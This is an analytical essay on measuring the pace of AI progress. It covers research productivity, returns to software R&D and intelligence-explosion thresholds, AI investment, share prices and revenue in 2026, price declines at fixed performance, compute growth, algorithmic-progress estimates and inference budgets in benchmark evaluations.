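Some critics question the measure of output. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) describes Alexey Guzey's argument that total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) is a bad measure of innovation. Guzey also argues that a few selected industries can't represent research as a whole. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

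These objections damage the figure for the whole economy much more than the figure for chips, where output is a count of transistors. The company data were meant to address the concern that the cases were selectively chosen. These data are broader but weaker evidence, since a company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas.

Exponential growth is harder to defend as the baseline, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions its use as the benchmark. If a team of constant size adds two bushels per acre every year, that is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels and 1% when it is 200. By the definition above, the team's productivity has halved, though it does as much for farmers as before. An OECD chapter notes that constant research effort did go with constant absolute gains for some crops.

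For chips, the result reverses when progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 150,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because the theories they are testing predict constant percentage growth, and because living standards also tend to grow that way. Their medical cases answer the objection better, because these count drugs and years of life in absolute terms and still show falling productivity.

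Another complaint is that counting ideas ignores differences in their quality. A count of new drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure, which is one reason Bloom and colleagues used years of life saved. Different measures of productivity also disagree, as Castellacci and colleagues find for science. *Science is getting harder*, however, cites a set of indicators with a trend similar to the one in technology.

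*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that falling output per researcher doesn't prove that ideas are scarcer, because something may have gone wrong with how people do research. The cause matters a lot for science policy, because institutions can be reformed, but less for measuring the pace of AI, since headcount is a misleading indicator either way.

### Estimates for AI software

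Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to AI in a 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, which Clancy covers in a literature review. The thesis found that research productivity in machine learning was falling too. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for indirect signs and finds that AI papers had more co-authors and longer reference lists in 2023 than in 1983. These trends suggest researchers have to learn more before they can contribute, but they don't measure progress itself.

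Besiroglu later worked with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho on estimates of the returns to software research, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises. The authors were interested in whether $r$ is above 1, because of what would happen if AI did all the research. Research effort would then depend on how efficient the AI is. With a fixed stock of computers $c$, effort becomes $S = cA$, and the idea production function turns into

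$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, $r$ is above 1 and the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, so each improvement brings the next one sooner, even without more computers. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down.

The best data came from the chess program Stockfish, where the number of tests developers run on proposed changes is a reasonable measure of effort. Epoch AI estimated $r$ for Stockfish at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.1. Central estimates were above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but each relies on a single average growth rate, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Estimates for the US economy are only 0.25 to 0.32.

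In a later analysis, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns for language models in two ways. Using the number of published papers as the measure of effort, they got a value clearly above 1. They then used OpenAI's own staff and computing power instead. Between 2022 and 2025 its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, the calculation is

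$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96,$$

where the numbers are the natural logarithms of those growth factors.

Both measures of effort leave things out. The paper count for language models omits ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. OpenAI's inputs omit what the company learned from academics. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise $r$. AI-assisted papers also inflate the paper count, which makes effort appear to grow faster than it did and the returns appear lower.

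The estimated returns to research effort also depend on whether labour or hardware produced the progress. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithmic gains are three- to fourfold a year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold (after an allowance for duplicated work) and hardware fourfold. Taking the gain as 3.5-fold, the returns are about 2.7 if labour produced all the progress and about 0.9 if hardware did.

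That distinction determines what automation could achieve, because a company that runs more AI researchers may still lack the computers to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill show that if labour accounts for only a third of effective input, the returns that matter for a software-only speed-up are a third of the usual estimate, which puts all of their estimates below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in one version of their model and complements in the other, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is more confident that software has been improving faster than research effort has grown, but it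 measures effort by the number of human researchers.

### When AI does some of the research

Headcount was never a good indicator of the pace, but it used to be a fair indicator of effort. It is losing that role too. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort $R$ as a mix of human researchers ($L$), compute for experiments ($E$) and compute for running AI models that help with the research ($K$). Its growth rate is an average weighted by each input's share of spending:

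$$g_R = s_L g_L + s_E g_E + s_K g_K.$$

Even without hiring, a company could increase its effort quickly through the last two terms. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforces of the leading companies would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, which he infers from an eightfold rise in code merged per contributor.

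The most striking public figure for $K$ is from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If those models went from 0.1% to 10% of all research spending and nothing else changed, the formula gives an increase in effort of only about 11%. No company publishes this spending share, so outsiders can't tell how much the 100-fold growth increased research effort.

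Total research spending would include all three inputs, but it would first need to be adjusted for prices. Bloom and colleagues could do this by dividing spending by wages. That doesn't work well for AI companies, which spend much of their money on computing power, because computing power gets cheaper every year while salaries do not.

AI researchers also change the theory, because effort no longer comes only from outside. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

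$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The last term is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set $r$ to 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The middle term, the effect of capability on research effort, therefore has to be at least $1/6.5$, which means each extra index point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

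Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and staff time is only one part of research.

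The 15% threshold may be too high, which makes the gap between it and 9% less reassuring. The value of 1 for $r$ assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the paper also lists a tenfold estimate, which would raise $r$ to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The method also assumes that algorithmic progress is steady. If it is already accelerating, dividing its growth rate by that of effort understates the returns, and the threshold is again too high. However, if effort is growing faster than assumed, as OpenAI's figure may indicate, the threshold would be higher.

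Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, describe the calibration as very loose in a METR note with the same title. They think an acceleration could fade for several reasons, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Measuring the pace of progress alone also wouldn't show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without it. For example, a company that doubles its spending on compute may speed up for a while with no help from AI systems that do research.

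Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier approach: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, then hiring many more people or adding many AI systems that do research probably wouldn't speed up progress much.

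## Do funding, revenue and prices show the pace?

AI companies publish little about their research, but investors require them to report their finances. In the autumn of 2026, investment hit a record, but OpenAI's revenue stalled and AI shares fell. At the same time, models were solving famous mathematical problems.

### Investment

Most AI investment appears in company accounts as capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars:

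| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The October total is nearly 80% higher than the 2025 total. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI.

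Some of this money has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing business. Even the computing share takes time to become useful. Google put about 65% of its technical investment that quarter into servers and networking equipment, and 35% into data centres, which can last up to 40 years. A server can start work soon after delivery if a building with power is ready for it, but a new building may take years. Meta, for example, is helping to pay for two data-centre projects that it will start leasing only in 2028 and 2029. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. This year's spending is therefore hard to compare with this year's models, because some of it pays for capacity that later generations of AI will use.

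Long-term commitments reach even further ahead. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to its securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if the company expects to grow enormously. The commitments are good evidence of what managers believe, and some of them have seen unreleased models. But a company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind.

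Private funding is even harder to read as a trend because a few deals dominate it. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, the largest ever. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, after it cut both the round's size and its target valuation. Anthropic's debut would cause a huge jump in any funding series even if its models hadn't changed. Adding funding to capital expenditure would also count some money twice, since AI developers pay cloud companies, which then buy chips.

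### The fall in AI shares

Share prices respond faster than investment, and investors have a strong incentive to notice if AI is speeding up. Autumn 2026 was a good test of whether prices track the pace. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US index, reached a record on October 6, the day OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts. On November 5 it fell 5.5%, to 11.9% below that record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 set its ECI record four days later. The index lost another 2.4% on December 4, the date on OpenAI's papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

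The Nasdaq fell during one of the most productive periods AI has had, so using it to measure the pace would have wrongly suggested a slowdown. The reported causes of the fall had little to do with what AI models could do. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would hold up data centres, higher interest rates, and doubts about the return on AI spending. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the triggers in December were a late quarterly report from the chipmaker Nvidia and news of OpenAI's weak sales. Only the weak sales, which were of GPT-6.2, had much to do with a model.

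A standard formula shows how much interest rates alone can matter. If a company will pay its shareholders $D$ next year, the payments grow at a rate $g$ forever, and investors require a return of $r$, the shares are worth

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}.$$

If the growth rate $g$ is 4%, raising the discount rate $r$ from 8% to 9% cuts the company's value by a fifth, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. Faster AI progress would show up in $g$, but $g$ also depends on whether the company gets the profits.

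Shares in different parts of the industry can move in opposite directions. On December 4 an index of chip companies fell 6.4% while Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in value in October after its advertising revenue growth slowed, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Advertising pays for much of Alphabet's AI investment, but its growth is a poor indicator of what the models can do.

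One autumn can't prove that share prices never contain information about capability. Investors may have expected rapid progress before October, in which case even spectacular results would not raise prices. The fall in prices may also be a useful warning about inputs. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the US expects to add in 2028. Fitzgerald puts the four large companies' combined free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. If the companies have to borrow more, a fall in investors' confidence could slow the growth of computing power a year or two later.

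### Revenue

Revenue depends on what customers do with today's models, so it is less speculative than a share price. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but businesses won't keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. He adds that competition from open models tends to keep prices below what the work is worth, so revenue is more likely to understate usefulness than overstate it.

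The figures vary in quality, though, since Anthropic's come from a securities filing and OpenAI's come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. A company can also raise its revenue by selling below cost. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, so its growth doesn't seem to depend on selling far below cost.

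Todd's figures for yearly revenue growth, which leave out Google's Gemini, rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue grew. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. But its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 ($1.47^4$), compared with 35 for growth of 144%. The twelvefold increase doesn't show this slowdown because it includes the surge in the spring. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal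 target.

Revenue growth has slowed sharply without a matching slowdown in capability. Price cuts are one reason. If a developer halves its price and usage doubles, revenue stays flat. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise its quarterly growth from 47% to about 52%. This correction is rough, because the lower prices probably led some customers to use more, and it leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

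The supply of computing power may explain more about revenue. Todd calculated that Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, and thought this couldn't last because computing power was too scarce. In the third quarter the company was still buying capacity under short-term deals, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. When a developer has no spare capacity, a better model can't bring in many more sales unless the developer raises its prices, so revenue depends on how fast builders finish data centres.

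A single company's sales also depend on its competitors. According to the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI spent most of the year trying to catch up with Anthropic, which led in coding and productivity tools. When customers switch between the two, both companies' growth rates change even if the best available model stays the same. Adding up all developers' revenue would remove this effect, but Gemini's revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

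Revenue can also lag behind capability. Businesses need time to try out a model and reorganise their work around it, so much of this quarter's revenue may come from abilities that models had months ago. If progress slowed, revenue could go on accelerating for a while as more people adopted existing models. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's October mathematics results had no customers, so its abilities didn't show up in revenue. Revenue is useful for checking whether several years of benchmark gains have made models more valuable, but a single quarter's growth is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

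### The price of a fixed level of performance

Another approach is to measure how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. This avoids part of the scale problem, because dollars have equal units and a true zero. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Price of Progress* for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software).

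They began with the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that each model processed during a test. Multiplying this by the lowest available price per token gave the cost of running the test. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{Y}{1-Y} + \beta_2 t,$$

where $Y$ is the share of tasks solved and $t$ is time in years. The second term accounts for differences in score, so $\beta_2$ measures how the price of the same score changes. The annual price reduction is a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$. The main analysis covers only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

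| Benchmark | Annual price reduction | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32.2 | – | – |

A price can fall because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues removed most of the effect of profits by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can offer, leaving sellers little room for a large margin. They then divided the annual factor of price decline by 1.43, because the hardware cost of a given amount of computing was falling by 30% a year. They attribute the remaining factor of about three to algorithmic progress.

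That estimate depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers have other goals, such as speed. If so, the threefold figure describes the best-value models rather than the whole field. The rate also varies by score, with the price of the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores falling 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

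An earlier analysis by Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell much faster, by 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It compared prices per token, which doesn't account for reasoning models using far more tokens to answer the same question. It also covered an earlier period and fewer models.

The newest level of performance gets more expensive even as older levels get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

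Part of the progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more per answer. Among best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold with cost held constant. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software. It disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had set GPQA-Diamond records, though seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and cost. The twofold rate is more relevant to a business with a fixed budget, and the 3.7-fold rate to someone worried about what a wealthy attacker could do.

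These price data end in November 2025, and the hardware adjustment may not work for 2026. Todd reported that the price of renting computing power had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% annually. Suppose chip rental prices rise 30% in a year while the price of reaching a fixed score falls 4.6-fold. Algorithms would have to improve about sixfold to produce that fall, but the old adjustment, which assumes rental prices drop about 30% a year, would put the improvement at 3.2-fold.

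An error of that size matters for forecasts of AI improving itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research by separating the share of tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much it gets done per unit of computing power (efficiency). Progress can keep accelerating without more computers or researchers only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would reduce the uncertainty more than knowing all the model's other inputs combined.

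## How closely does computing power track capability?

AI companies buy so much computing power largely because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers therefore often use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Their justification is a set of formulas known as scaling laws, which link a language model's prediction error to the compute that went into training it. A model in training repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. As training compute $C$ increases, the error $L$ on new text falls along a smooth curve:

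$$L(C) = L_\infty + kC^{-\alpha}.$$

$L_\infty$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws widely known in 2020. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected their advice on how to divide compute, finding that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in experiments with small models. At that value, ten times as much compute reduces the error above $L_\infty$ by about 19%.

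A model that predicts text well may still be unable to do useful work, but benchmark scores have also tended to rise with compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after allowing for release date and developer. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

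Outsiders can also estimate compute without testing the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. If 100,000 chips can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a developer runs them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the total is about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. For a standard model, outsiders can instead use the formula $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

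Both methods need facts that the leading companies now mostly keep secret. Epoch AI's summary of key findings lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be about ten times higher, but the public can't check whether anyone has trained a model that large.

### How fast is compute growing?

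Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The table compares the growth in training compute with other series from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and with Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time in months |
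|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 |
| Computing power of all AI chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 |
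| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 8 |

The trends in the first and third rows can't both continue for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the world's chips grow 2.6-fold, the run's share of all chips nearly doubles every year, unless developers also train for longer. At that rate, if the largest run uses 2% of the world's capacity, the largest run six years later would need all of it.

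Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index of the capacity to run agents, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw compute. Capacity measured this way grew faster than raw compute. Memory and chip links often limit how fast a model can generate text, so a chip with the same arithmetic speed but better memory can serve more agents. Measuring FLOP alone would miss that improvement.

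Chip sales are a poor guide to the frontier in particular because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, much of the world's capacity goes to smaller developers, open models and systems unrelated to language. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. Growth in sales may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find this statistically significant and suggests it could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the totals are estimates from financial reports and analysts, because chipmakers often don't publish exact sales.

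### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Effective compute adjusts training compute $C$ for differences in method by multiplying it by $A$, the gain from algorithmic progress. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, $10^{25}$ FLOP today is equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP with the older algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher investment and 3 from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year.

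Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in compute then drops to twofold, its logarithmic rate halves, from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Effective compute still grows sixfold, and its logarithmic rate falls by only 28%, from 2.48 to 1.79. Better algorithms partly offset the slowdown in compute, provided they keep improving at the same rate.

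Nobody can observe $A$ directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from a capability score that combines many benchmarks, the method behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability is

$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b,$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. The average was 0.168. They then calculated $b$ for successive frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year.

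This estimate relies on just three families of Meta's Llama models. Two imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Extra compute helped less in the third family, so algorithms must account for more of the overall improvement. With statistical error included, the gains range from a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

Earlier work used simpler measures of performance. According to Tadepalli's summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute and averages the trends using partly subjective weights. The lowest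 estimate, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, comes from training experiments that hold data and model size fixed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Experiments with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sum of known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error of published models | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
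| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score of frontier models | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60-fold | – |

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. Mertens and colleagues found three very different rates in one dataset. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. But the compute used by the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold by the end of the data, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because later developers can train on existing models' answers. The higher rates are relevant to how soon a low-compute model will match today's best, and the lower ones to how fast the frontier moves.

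### Do the gains depend on scale?

All these estimates give algorithmic progress as a single number for small and huge models alike. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they reduced it less than tenfold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023.

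The Chinchilla correction and the switch from LSTMs (an older type of language model) to transformers (the design nearly all language models now use) seem to account for most of the missing gain. Both changes help large models more than small ones. In experiments at two scales, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same error at the smaller scale, and 29 times as much at the larger. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even an early transformer gives a gain of about 350-fold.

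This pattern follows from the scaling laws. If the error falls as $C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $C^{-b}$ with the new one, the compute saved is proportional to

$$C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

With $a = 0.06$ and $b = 0.09$, for example, the exponent is one third, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the same invention worth ten times as much, even without any new ideas.

Measured algorithmic progress can be a side effect of buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. The algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Developers who stay at small scales benefit much less from the same inventions. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain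 from Moore's law.

The exact figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the total depends on extrapolating small differences in slope. The paper's current text puts that total at 3,360-fold, but its conference abstract puts it at 6,930-fold. The experiments also leave out reasoning models. Even so, they make it risky to treat compute and algorithms as independent sources of progress, as the 28% calculation does.

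### Where training compute misleads

Training compute had been growing steadily since 2020, so it did not signal the faster rise in ECI scores that began with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the switch to reasoning models raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large conventional model, scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier.

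Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their data are inconclusive, because the best model in their last period is GPT-4.5, although several reasoning models that score higher on Ho and colleagues' scale were already out. Their starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also odd, because it was well behind GPT-4 at the time. They therefore find that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI's trend gives about 13-fold for the same period.

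Small models weaken the link between training compute and capability in two opposite ways. Ruiloba Portilla finds that, relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends, developers train ever smaller models on ever more data, with model size halving about every 15 months. This makes models cheaper to run but gives up some performance per unit of training compute. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. The small model's training compute then looks low for its performance because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

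The final training run also uses only a small part of a company's compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that this run takes a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, based on an estimate for 2024. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A company could therefore speed up its research substantially without training a larger model, and its training compute would not change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research and inference as well as training.

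### Compute at the time of use

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, can partly replace training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP scored 70% using 111,000 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, about 14 times as many. More training still gave higher scores at every inference budget, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. Inference also costs money on every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

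A model's score therefore depends on how much the evaluator is willing to spend. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave each model far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In half of the main runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit to theirs.

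| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

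Gains in software were small partly because the limits were already generous. The mathematics result is less certain because the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one changes the score by more than eight points. They also gave credit if any submission was right. On most benchmarks, scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to what a user would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on correctness and 8.3 without it.

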